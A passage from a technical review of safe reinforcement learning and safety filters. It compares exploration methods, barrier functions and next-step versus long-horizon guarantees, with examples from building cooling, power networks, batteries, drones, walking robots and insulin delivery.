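The second experiment imitated a real learning phase, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The algorithm updated its model and its balls after every 100 episodes of 20 steps. One version explored only in a ball around the nominal action. The other also picked two random actions on the surface of an existing ball after each update, computed the largest safe ball around each, and kept those with a radius above 0.2, up to 14 balls in total. This second version drew all the actions in each exploration sequence from one randomly chosen ball. The table gives the model error after 1,000 episodes.

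| Exploration | Error bound at 95% confidence | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

Several balls cover more of the action space, so the data vary more and the error bound falls faster. A smaller error bound allows larger balls, and even the original ball around the nominal action grew larger than in the single-ball version. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so if the variety of its data stayed the same, the single-ball version would need roughly 37,000 steps instead of 20,000 to reach a bound of 0.0224. The advantage of using several balls shrank as more data came in.

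On one fancoil, 20,000 steps take almost seven days. The real time would be longer, because every episode starts from the same state, so the controller has to run the nominal action between episodes until the temperature settles. Lu and colleagues still expect exploration to be much quicker in practice, because many fancoils can explore at the same time and the controller does not need an accurate model of conditions that good control never produces.

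They do not report the number of violations, and safety in expectation would allow some. Random sequences drawn from a ball will rarely bring the expected temperature up to the limit, but a learned policy that saves electricity might often do so.

It is also unclear how the controller explored in the early rounds. If the single-ball version had an error bound of 0.0305 after 20,000 steps, its bound after the first 2,000 was probably near 0.1, more than twice the largest error for which the first experiment found a ball. Unless the second experiment used a looser temperature limit, the test could not have certified any exploration then. The controller presumably relied on a ball of radius 0.1 around the nominal action, which the algorithm assumes is safe from the start. An engineer who wants to use the method should therefore know a small range of safe actions, not just one.

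### Plans that are safe for every plausible model

An action ball has to be small because the controller ignores its measurements during an episode. A controller that replans from each new state can explore further, as the pendulum planner of Koller and colleagues did. Prajapat and colleagues say that earlier planners of this kind generally did not guarantee that the controller would learn the dynamics accurately enough, and they prove such a guarantee for a controller that never resets the system.

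Their controller keeps a set of plausible models, which contains every model that agrees with all confidence bounds so far. It then looks for a plan that meets two conditions:

- Under every plausible model and every disturbance, the system stays within its limits and ends in a known control invariant set.
- Under at least one plausible model, the system passes through a state and action where the model is still very uncertain.

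The controller carries out the plan, updates the set of models with the new data and repeats the search. It stops exploring when no plan meets both conditions.

Prajapat and colleagues argue that a controller learns something by steering toward an uncertain state, even though it may miss that state because it does not know the dynamics. If the system ends up close to the planned state, the controller gets the measurement it wanted. If the system ends up far away, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path, and the measurements there are informative.

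For this argument to work, the uncertainty at the planned state must be at least

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1})\,(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta).$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the smallest uncertainty that counts as informative, $\bar\eta$ bounds the noise and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. $L$ limits how much a deviation can grow per step, and $L_w$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes between nearby states. Suppose $\varepsilon_c$ and $\bar\eta$ are both 0.01, $L_w = 1$ and the plan has ten steps. Then $\varepsilon_d$ is about 0.10 if deviations shrink by 20% per step and about 0.53 if they grow by 20% per step. The controller in an unstable system may therefore stop exploring while its one-step predictions are still quite uncertain. More data would not help much, because half of the 0.53 comes from the noise.

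The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The confidence bounds hold for all rounds together, so the failure probability $\delta$ does not add up across rounds. Halving $\varepsilon_c$ makes the bound on the number of rounds at least four times as large.

Exploring the whole state space would waste time if the task needs only part of it. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the reward the best plan could earn under the most favourable plausible model with the reward a safe plan is sure to earn. It stops exploring once the two are close, and until then it replans as soon as it has new data. It always keeps a plan that leads back to the invariant set, but it does not have to return there before continuing. Prajapat and colleagues report that it quickly reached near-optimal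 behaviour in car racing and drone navigation without compromising safety.

The assumptions are strong. The controller must start with a known invariant set for all plausible models and be able to steer the system between any two states in it. For SageDynX, the dynamics inside this set must already be known to within $\varepsilon_c$. The practical version also replaces the full set of plausible models with finitely many samples.

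Even under these assumptions, the controller can only discover behaviour that it can reach through a series of safe changes to its policy. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously at medium speeds but runs smoothly at low and high speeds. A controller that starts at low speed and increases it gradually will stop below the dangerous range and never reach the safe high speeds.

### Sampling models to limit the cost of each episode

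SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also explores under many models at once, but it limits the expected total cost of an episode rather than constraining each state. Before learning, it draws $M$ complete models from a Gaussian process, and it later clips them to the confidence bounds as data accumulate. In every episode, it considers only policies whose expected cost is below the budget by a margin under all $M$ models, and it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

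The policy must also visit enough uncertain states. This condition has no effect when the most rewarding policy already meets it, and learning ends when safe policies can no longer meet it. The algorithm therefore needs no separate exploration bonus, which designers would otherwise have to tune.

The number of samples the guarantee requires grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose a sample has a 1% chance of being close enough to the true dynamics in each variable. For 95% confidence, a system with two variables then needs about 30,000 samples and a system with four needs about 300 million, while the experiments used 30.

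The margin is also hard to achieve. If the closest sample is within $\zeta$ of the truth, the theorem requires a margin of

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of the episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 steps, two state variables, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, even a margin of 1 requires a sample within 0.000007 of the truth. The proof thus shows that the approach is sound in principle, but it says little about how safe 30 samples are.

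SBSRL was tested with 30 samples on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs each. It stayed within its budget in every episode. A version that enforced the budget only under the average model exceeded it in both tasks. Another variant drew new models after each episode, and on the cart its worst excess averaged 0.025 over the five runs. The reported mean and standard deviation match one run with an excess of about 0.13 and four with none. The planner penalises violations but does not rule them out, which may have contributed to the excess.

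The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car, which acts 60 times per second, to reach a goal behind tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, and started from recorded drives. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and kept the kinetic energy it lost in collisions within the limit. A limit above zero would permit light collisions.

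### A cautious policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues let a new policy act only while a cautious one could still finish the episode within the cost budget. At each step, their algorithm SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the estimate is 12, the new policy may act. If the estimate is 16, the cautious policy takes over. The rule resembles model predictive shielding, but uses a remaining budget instead of a terminal set.

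SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step, which avoids searching for the worst plausible model. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the new policy can act for longer.

The new policy trains in simulations on the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulation ends when the rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid these switches wherever it can do better on its own.

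Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, goes to zero. ActSafe, an earlier method, first explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly during that phase. Wendl and colleagues' proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. A policy trained on ordinary driving may not satisfy this assumption in a skid.

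In five simulated tasks, the cautious policies were trained with slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within its safety budget throughout learning in all five. Three other methods earned no more reward than SOOPER on the tasks where they stayed within budget. The safety results are typically averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. On a real race car with three tyres in its way, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within budget throughout learning, over five runs.

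In another test, the cautious policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated robot. On a real machine, someone would have to collect such data safely. Both this paper and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* leave limits on individual states to future work.

### Training with a filter in place

Using a safety filter during training changes what the controller learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites several earlier papers, including the 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues, for the view that hard safety constraints interfere with learning or lower final performance. It also cites reports of oscillation between the policy and the filter, which Koller and colleagues had warned about.

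The paper proves that a good enough filter need not lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve. Let $\Omega$ be the largest control invariant set within the limits, and let $U(x)$ be the set of actions guaranteed to keep the next state in $\Omega$. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ leaves every action in $U(x)$ unchanged and replaces every other action with one from $U(x)$. During training, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes $u$, the system carries out $\phi(x,u)$, and the learner receives the resulting reward.

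The proof compares the best value that the learner can reach by proposing any action with the best value that a designer could reach by choosing only safe actions:

$$\max_{u}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,u)) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\} \;=\; \max_{u\in U(x)}\big\{r(x,u) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected future reward, $\rho$ is the discount factor and $x'$ is the state after the action the system carries out. The two sides are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the actions in $U(x)$. Learning with the filter therefore has the same optimal value as finding the best safe policy. A policy that is within some small distance of the optimum in training is within the same distance of the best safe policy when it runs through the filter.

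The theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega$, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, an RL algorithm that converges without a filter also converges with one, provided that its other convergence conditions still hold, such as trying all relevant actions often enough. The theorem gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

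The theorem also compares the policy only with other safe policies. If the fastest route passes through a forbidden area, the filter will make the trip slower, as any safety limit would. A filter that protects a smaller invariant set can at best give the best policy within that set. The barrier that required the car to keep a distance of 50 m at 10 m/s would therefore lower performance however long the policy trained. This may reconcile the theorem with some of the earlier evidence, since few real filters are perfect.

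### Tests with two learned filters

The experiments used a simulated robot car with two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. Both filters relied on a fallback policy trained with RL. The *value-based* filter used a learned function to assess whether a proposed action was safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the simulated car came almost to a stop without a violation.

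With the rollout-based filter, no violation occurred in any of the five training runs on either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, which the paper attributes to errors in the learned function, but fewer than either unfiltered method. One unfiltered method used the same RL algorithm as the filtered runs, soft actor-critic, and ended episodes at a violation. The other was CPO.

In the goal task, the filtered policies earned about the same reward as soft actor-critic. In the circle task, policies with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned clearly more reward than the other methods. Driving fast near the wall often causes a crash in the circle task, so the filter probably prevented many wasted episodes. This is less of a problem in the goal task, because the shortest path is often clear.

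The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. It excludes the 2 million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained. The rollout-based filter also used the simulator itself as its dynamics model. On a real machine with a learned model, it would need error margins, which would make it less permissive.

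The comparison with CPO is weaker than it looks. The paper states that all methods had the same model capacity, but its appendix lists layers of 64 neurons for CPO and 256 for the other policies. CPO needed many more steps to converge, after which it reached about the same reward as the other methods in the goal task but a lower reward than the rollout-based filter in the circle task.

### Removing the filter or changing the system

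The theorem covers a policy only if its actions pass through the same filter during execution, because the policy may not have learned to act safely without it. In the braking car example, full braking is the only safe action at the edge of the car's largest control invariant set. The filter applies full braking there whatever the policy proposes, so every proposal leads to the same reward and next state, and the training signal does not favor braking. A policy that always proposes to accelerate could therefore be optimal with the filter and still hit the wall without it. The experiments did not test removing the filter.

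A designer who may have to remove the filter can train the policy to imitate the corrected actions, as Kim, Kim and colleagues did, or penalise it for each correction. Neither method guarantees that the policy is safe without the filter. Replacing the filter with a more cautious one keeps the system safe if the new filter is valid, but the policy may perform poorly because it never learned what to do when the new filter intervenes.

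SOOPER needs its cautious policy during execution for a similar reason. Wendl and colleagues' guarantee applies to the two policies combined with the switching rule, since the new policy alone may have learned unsafe behaviour in simulation. SBSRL's theorem instead applies to the final policy itself, which can run without a filter.

A change in the system can invalidate both the policy and the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends computing a filter once and reusing it for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the limits stay the same. The robot car can therefore keep its filter when a new goal requires a new policy. Worn brakes or a wet road lengthen its stopping distance, so in those cases it needs a new filter before a new policy.

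The methods for exploration share this weakness, since their proofs assume fixed dynamics. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the largest parameter error for which they found a safe ball was 2.15%, and a dirty air filter might well cause a change that large over a few months. Prajapat and colleagues keep only models that satisfy every confidence bound so far. If the system changes enough to violate one of these bounds, new data cannot bring the true model back into the set of remaining models. The controller would have to discard the old bounds and start again from a set that is safe for the changed system.

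Execution also lasts much longer than exploration. The cooling unit's exploration phase took 20,000 steps, whereas a year of operation has more than a million. A risk per step of 0.00001 adds up to at most 20% over the exploration phase, but it could make a violation almost certain within a year. A filter that was good enough for exploration may therefore need a wider margin for execution, even though the model has become more accurate.

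## Which settings can rely on next-step safety, and which need more?

A next-step guarantee is enough if every permitted state has a next-step safe action. For the invented room, one line of arithmetic settled the matter, but engineers can rarely compute the sets $S_k$ for a hotel or a walking robot. Five questions about the system give a first answer without that computation:

1. Does the action affect the limited variable within one step?
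2. Can the actuators overcome the system's momentum and the worst disturbance from every permitted state?
3. Is there an action that always restores safety in time?
4. Is a brief violation tolerable, or is it irreversible?
5. Can someone stop or reset the system?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, then $S_1 = S_0$ and a next-step check is enough. Otherwise the controller needs a control invariant set, and the answer to the third question is the action that keeps the system inside it. That action must work in time, whereas Lu and colleagues assume only that their nominal cooling action *eventually* ends routine violations. The last two questions concern how serious a mistake would be, and therefore how strong the guarantee has to be.

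The second question is usually the hardest. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge with control barrier functions is finding one whose set is control invariant under bounded actions, and using it afterwards is comparatively easy. For anything that has to stop, the number of steps it needs to do so shows how serious the problem is. A vehicle with speed $v$, braking deceleration $b$ and time step $\Delta t$ needs $v/(b\,\Delta t)$ steps, which was 40 for the braking car. A warehouse cart that never exceeds 0.25 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs one step of 0.1 s, in which it rolls 1.25 cm. The cart can therefore use a next-step check with a margin of 1.25 cm, as long as it brakes fully whenever the check fails.

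Designers can also choose the step length, within limits. With a longer step, a delayed effect arrives before the next decision, which can change the answer to the first question from "no" to "yes". But the check must then cover everything that happens during the step, and the controller has fewer chances to react.

### Tuning a heat pump

Some learning problems consist of separate trials. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) tuned the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. The learner picks a subcooling setpoint, which is how far the refrigerant should cool below its condensation temperature. The setpoint affects efficiency and the pressure at the compressor outlet, which must stay below 21 bar. In each trial, which takes about 300 seconds, the learner sets a value, waits for the system to settle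 and averages the measurements over 60 seconds.

Garg and colleagues treat this as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect later situations. If one trial counts as one step, the 15 °C setpoint, which is known to be safe, is available at every step. No earlier choice can remove that option, so a next-step guarantee is enough.

The method needs no model of the pressure. It first tries setpoints 0.5 °C on either side of 15 °C to find out which direction raises the pressure, then takes smaller steps as the pressure approaches the limit. It stops 1 bar below the limit, where the step would be less than 0.2 °C. In simulation, it took 18 trials (an hour and a half) to settle at 23.7 °C. The best setpoint was 24 °C, and the pressure reached its limit at 25 °C. Random exploration took 25 trials and exploration driven by uncertainty took 22. Both broke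 the limit, as expected, because they could choose any setpoint up to 40 °C and had no information about the pressure.

On a real vehicle on a test bench, the method caused no violation under two operating conditions and came within 2% of the best performance. These were easy tests of safety, however. The best setpoint was 14.4 °C, and the pressure limit was at least 6.8 °C higher. (The paper lists a critical setpoint of 21.2 °C for a limit of 21 bar and 25.3 °C for a stricter limit of 19 bar. The two values look swapped.)

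The step-size rule has no proof. It depends on a constant that the engineers choose by hand, and Garg and colleagues warn that too large a value can cause a violation. The rule also uses measurements taken after the system has settled, so a brief pressure peak in the first minutes of a trial would not make the next step smaller.

The risks of separate trials still add up. The bandit assumption that one trial doesn't affect the next also fails if a trial has a lasting effect on the system. For example, an engineer who tunes a battery's charging current by trial and error may age the battery a little with each trial.

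### Cooling and heating buildings

In a building, the limit applies to temperature, and air, walls and water all store heat. A brief violation is usually tolerable. Turning off the cooling equipment in a server room does not help, though, because the room gets hotter. The operator would have to stop the servers.

The largest recent test took place in a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on recorded data alone and let it set the fans and water valves of up to 11 cooling units. The air in front of the servers had to stay below 25 °C, and the sensors supplied data every two to five minutes. The policy has no safety filter. Instead, the reward contains a penalty for each sensor,

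$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T-\rho}\big),$$

where $T$ is the measured temperature and $\rho$ the threshold. The penalty is 0.05 at 3 °C below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 at 1 °C above it. Since it rises gradually, a policy could in principle accept slightly hot air in return for a large enough saving.

Zhan and colleagues observed no violation in more than 2,000 hours of operation, and the units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption than under conventional control. This ratio leaves out the electricity for chilling the water, and the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further. At one reading every five minutes, 2,000 hours contain 24,000 steps. Even if those steps were independent, the result would be compatible with a risk of 0.0125% per step, or about 13 hot readings a year. Most servers would survive that, but Zhan and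 colleagues say that production data centres tolerate no violations.

The operator relied on a different precaution, letting the policy control only 4 of the 11 units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small testbed of 22 servers, with the limit lowered to 22 °C. Two of the other learned controllers used less energy but broke the limit. The new method stayed within it in all three of its six-hour tests. The penalty worked well for this policy, but a reward-trained policy is not safe merely because the building responds slowly.

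The trials in two commercial buildings that the report described earlier used an explicit check. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the controller sampled a large set of permitted actions at each step and kept those that satisfied

$$\mu^c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma^c(s,a) \leq u.$$

Here $\mu^c$ is the average of several models' predictions of the quantity being limited, $\sigma^c$ measures how much the models disagree, and $u$ is the limit. This has the same form as the one-step Gaussian process check, but each prediction can be made as far ahead as its sensor takes to respond. If cold water takes 20 minutes to affect a reading, the models predict that reading 20 minutes ahead. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites.

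Limits on the actions themselves are simpler, but they can make a system harder to keep safe. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a learned controller for hotel cooling valves. It works on a five-minute cycle, and a fixed rule lets each valve move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so a closed valve needs 50 minutes to open fully.

Suppose a room warms by 0.5 °C per cycle with the valve closed and cools by 0.5 °C per cycle with the valve fully open, and the change is proportional in between. If the controller starts to open the valve as fast as the rule permits, the room still warms by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 °C over the next four cycles. The controller therefore has to start 1 °C below the limit, but a next-step check would let it wait until 0.4 °C below. The rule protects the valve from erratic commands, but without it the valve could open at once and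 a next-step check would be enough.

The controller of Ali and colleagues has so far run only in "shadow" mode on 104 units, logging its proposals while the existing system operates the valves. They state that its effects on comfort and energy are not yet established. On 18 months of real data from one hotel, their forecasts of the next-cycle temperature had an average error of 0.11 to 0.39 °C, depending on the type of unit, so a next-step check would need a margin well above that. The software may hand control to the learned policy if the policy's predicted violation rate is below 40%, and takes control back at a measured rate of 60%. Such thresholds make sense only if a violation causes nothing worse than discomfort.

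*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating trial in which a fixed layer blocked thermostat setpoints below 17 °C for both a learned controller and a predictive one. The paper credits this layer with ensuring that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures. The layer limits only the setpoint, so safety also depended on the heater being strong enough to reach 17 °C.

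A trained policy can have a safety guarantee for all time if its behaviour is regular enough. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) bounds how strongly the policy's output can react to a change in its input, estimates the same quantity for the building from recorded data, and uses both to look for a set of temperatures that the system never leaves. The estimate for the building is the weaker part, because the strongest possible reaction may be larger than any in the recorded data.

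### Power networks and batteries

The frequency of a power network falls when consumption exceeds generation, because the shortfall slows the rotating generators. Suppose a 50 Hz network suddenly loses 10% of its supply, and its generators store as much energy in their rotation as the network produces in five seconds. The frequency then falls by 0.5 Hz per second and would reach 49 Hz after two seconds. Inverters, the electronic devices that connect batteries and solar panels to the network, can add power almost at once. If they can add the full 10%, they can stop the fall at any frequency, so a next-step check on the frequency is enough. If they can add only 8%, the frequency keeps falling by 0.1 Hz per second, and no filter can prevent a violation.

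*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) starts with an ideal barrier filter that keeps the frequency within its limits for all time. That filter is impractical because it needs a central computer and a model of the network. The paper replaces it with small filters at the individual inverters that use only the local frequency and its rate of change. These filters react with a delay and measure with some error, so the paper derives bounds on how far the network can depart from its ideal behaviour and uses them to estimate possible violations of the frequency limits. The filters were tested in a detailed simulation of a standard network with 39 connection points. The guarantee therefore allows the frequency to exceed its limit by a calculated amount, and an engineer can compensate by setting the filter's limit slightly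 inside the real one.

Current limits need an even faster response, since too much current can damage an inverter's electronics. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) puts a barrier filter behind the inverter's ordinary controller. The filter adjusts the voltage only as needed to keep the current below its maximum. The ordinary controller can be almost anything, including most neural networks, as long as its output does not jump when the state changes slightly. As with any barrier, the inverter must also be able to produce the adjusted voltage.

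Stored energy is a separate problem, because a battery that holds 0.5 MWh and supplies 1 MW is empty after half an hour. Every next-step check on the frequency passes until then. An operator therefore needs a guarantee that lasts until other power stations can take over, and the state has to include the battery's charge.

Charging a battery also combines both types of limit. The voltage at a cell's terminals is roughly its resting voltage plus the current times the resistance. With a resting voltage of 3.9 V, a resistance of 0.05 Ω and a limit of 4.2 V, the charger can supply up to 6 A. Cutting the current lowers the voltage at once, so a next-step check protects this limit, but it may not protect a temperature limit. If the core is at 50 °C, the surface is at 40 °C and both store the same amount of heat per degree, the surface will warm towards 45 °C after the current stops, ignoring heat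 lost to the air. A charger that has to keep the surface below 42 °C must therefore stop before this point. Fast charging in the cold can also deposit metallic lithium inside the cell. Rest does not fully undo that damage, so occasional violations are not acceptable even if the battery seems to recover.

### Driving and flying

For an automated car, the safety limit applies to the distance to other objects. Braking takes several seconds at ordinary speeds, so the car needs a barrier that accounts for stopping distance or a plan that ends in a safe condition.

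A car is safe once it has stopped in front of a wall, but on a motorway other cars may hit it from behind, so the answer to the third question depends on what the other drivers do. This makes it hard to choose a backup manoeuvre. With a lane change as the backup, two of the three filters in the highway simulation of Kim and colleagues overrode the policy about a third of the time or more. The real-vehicle evidence in the earlier sections comes from a handful of runs with remote-controlled race cars, so it is of little use for judging safety on public roads.

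A drone reacts faster than a car, but it cannot stop by switching off. Its thrust changes its speed first and its height only after a delay. Brunke and colleagues used a pair of barrier functions to keep a quadrotor in its permitted set. Their hardware result is evidence for a one-step filter, but only for short flights near a floor.

The battery matters more on longer flights. Hovering keeps a drone clear of obstacles only while the charge lasts, so a drone that has to be safe for all time must plan to land. Suppose it is 600 m from its landing site at a height of 50 m, flies at 10 m/s and descends at 2 m/s. It needs 60 seconds to reach the site and 25 seconds to descend. Checking only that the battery will not be empty at the next step would let the drone fly away from the site until it could no longer return safely. A better check requires enough charge for 85 seconds of flight plus a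 reserve for wind, and the required charge increases as the drone flies farther away.

### Robot arms and walking robots

A slow arm with strong motors can often stop within a step, but the objects it touches may keep moving. If the arm pushes a bottle towards the edge of a table, the arm can stop safely but too late to keep the bottle from falling.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* deals with such interactions, and also with vehicles that skid, by imposing three conditions on each state before the robot may visit it:

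- The state itself satisfies the limit.
- From there, the robot can return to its known starting region without breaking the limit, whatever chance does.
- The robot can reach the state without first passing through a state that fails either of the other conditions.

The return condition describes a control invariant set. The arrival condition covers the risk that a robot aiming for a good state ends up in a bad one. The paper reports simulations and real-arm demonstrations. In the simulated arm task of Zhang and colleagues, a one-step safety layer without a distance signal still left 6.28% of steps unsafe.

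Walking robots combine slow recovery with surroundings that change quickly. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) give a four-legged robot two filters in a row. Laser sensors scan the surroundings 15 times per second, and a program turns the scans into a map of free and occupied cells. It then solves Poisson's equation on the free part of the map. The solution $h$ is zero at the edges of obstacles and positive between them, and serves as the barrier function.

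The first filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of velocities that stays close to the commanded one and satisfies the barrier condition at every planned step. It predicts moving obstacles by extrapolating $h$ at its recent rate of change. The second filter runs more often and uses only the present moment. It changes the plan's first velocity as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition, with an extra margin for the difference between the commanded velocity and the one the legs produce.

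Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the filters by rolling a football at the robot ten times for each design. At 1.0 m/s, no design led to a collision. With the planning filter alone, the robot stayed closest to the commanded motion but passed the ball with the smallest margins. With the fast filter alone, it kept larger margins but deviated more. With both filters together, it kept margins similar to those with the fast filter alone and deviated less. At 1.25 m/s, the robot avoided the ball in all ten trials with both filters together, but failed several times with each filter on its own.

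The likely reasons, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues, are that the planning filter updates too slowly for a fast ball, and that the fast filter tends to make the robot back away while its model ignores the robot's top speed. In an invented example, a robot backs away at its top speed of 1 m/s from a ball that is 2 m away and moving at 1.25 m/s. The ball gains 0.25 m every second and hits the robot after 8 seconds. Stepping 0.4 m to the side at half that speed would take the robot out of the ball's path in 0.8 seconds. A filter that considers only the present moment does not favor the sidestep, because both movements satisfy the barrier condition at first.

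Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so the experiment is better evidence for how the designs rank than for how reliable the best one is. The system also avoided a person and a dog, and a version on a humanoid robot avoided a person, but only in demonstrations.

The proof also has gaps. It covers the whole robot only if the walking controller corrects velocity errors quickly enough compared with the rate at which the barrier lets the robot approach an obstacle. For a learned walking controller with unknown behaviour, Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until performance is adequate, but this tuning does not verify that the condition holds. The barrier condition in the proof also puts no limit on the robot's velocity, so the proof does not cover a ball that the robot cannot outrun. Because the plan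 has no terminal set, the argument that the rest of an old plan is always a valid new plan does not apply.

### Insulin that nobody can take back

Automated insulin delivery gets the least favourable answers to the five questions. A sensor measures glucose, and a pump injects insulin under the skin. The insulin acts over several hours, and the pump cannot remove it. Low blood glucose can make a person lose consciousness, while high glucose is much less urgent, so the lower and upper glucose limits call for different guarantees.

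A simplified model shows what the guarantee against low glucose has to include. Let $G$ be the glucose level in mmol/L, with a lower limit of 3.9, and let $I$ be the *insulin on board*, the units already injected that have not yet acted. The pump chooses a dose $u$ every five minutes. In each step, 5% of the insulin on board acts, and every unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L in total:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t - 0.125\,I_t, \qquad I_{t+1} = 0.95\,I_t + u_t.$$

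Suppose a person has a glucose level of 9 and no insulin on board, and a learned controller proposes 3 units. The next reading will be 9 whatever the dose, so a next-step check would accept 3 units or even 30. Two hours after a 3-unit dose, glucose falls below the limit, and it then approaches 1.5. A filter that looked 30 minutes ahead would react an hour and a half after the dose, when it could only prevent further doses.

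The barrier function for this model is

$$h = G - 3.9 - 2.5\,I,$$

the distance from the limit after all the insulin has acted. Stopping the pump leaves $h$ unchanged, as full braking did for the car, and every dose lowers it. The largest safe dose is therefore $(9-3.9)/2.5 = 2.04$ units. With this function, a check of one step protects all later steps, even though the insulin acts for hours.

The number 2.5 differs between people and changes with exercise and illness. If the true value is 3, a dose of 2.04 units takes glucose down to 2.9. A filter that must be safe for every value up to 3 may allow only 1.7 units, which leaves glucose higher on most days. Learning the value by trying larger doses is risky, because the controller sees the full effect only after hours and cannot correct it. Eating sugar quickly restores safety, but this backup works only if someone is awake and notices the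 alarm.

### Choosing the weakest adequate guarantee

The table applies when the dynamics model is accurate or the check includes a margin for the model's error. A system that fits several rows needs the guarantees listed in all of them.

| Property of the system | Weakest adequate guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial settles before the next, and a safe setting is always available | Next-step safety for each trial, with the permitted risk divided among the trials | Tuning a heat pump |
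| The action works within one step and can counter the worst disturbance from every permitted state | Next-step safety | Terminal voltage of a charging battery |
| The action is strong enough but takes effect $m$ steps late | Safety over $m+1$ steps | The two-variable system of Lu and colleagues |
| Brief violations are harmless and the system recovers | A limit on the expected number or duration of violations, with a fallback | Comfort in a hotel room |
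| Limited force or a limit on how fast the actuator moves, with a known control invariant set | A one-step check that keeps the system in that set | A braking car, a slow cooling valve |
| Limited force, and only a small control invariant set is known | A multi-step plan that ends in that set, with the last valid plan in storage | A drone that can always land |
| The surroundings change faster than the planner can update | The same plan, with a fast one-step check between updates | A walking robot near moving objects |
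| A store of energy runs down | Safety until the planned end or refill, with the store as part of the state | A battery that supports a power network |
| Past actions continue to act and nobody can withdraw them | A one-step check on a set that counts their whole remaining effect, for every plausible strength of that effect | Insulin delivery |
| Noise has no bound, and a violation is irreversible | A stated probability of safety over the whole period of use | A drone in gusty wind |
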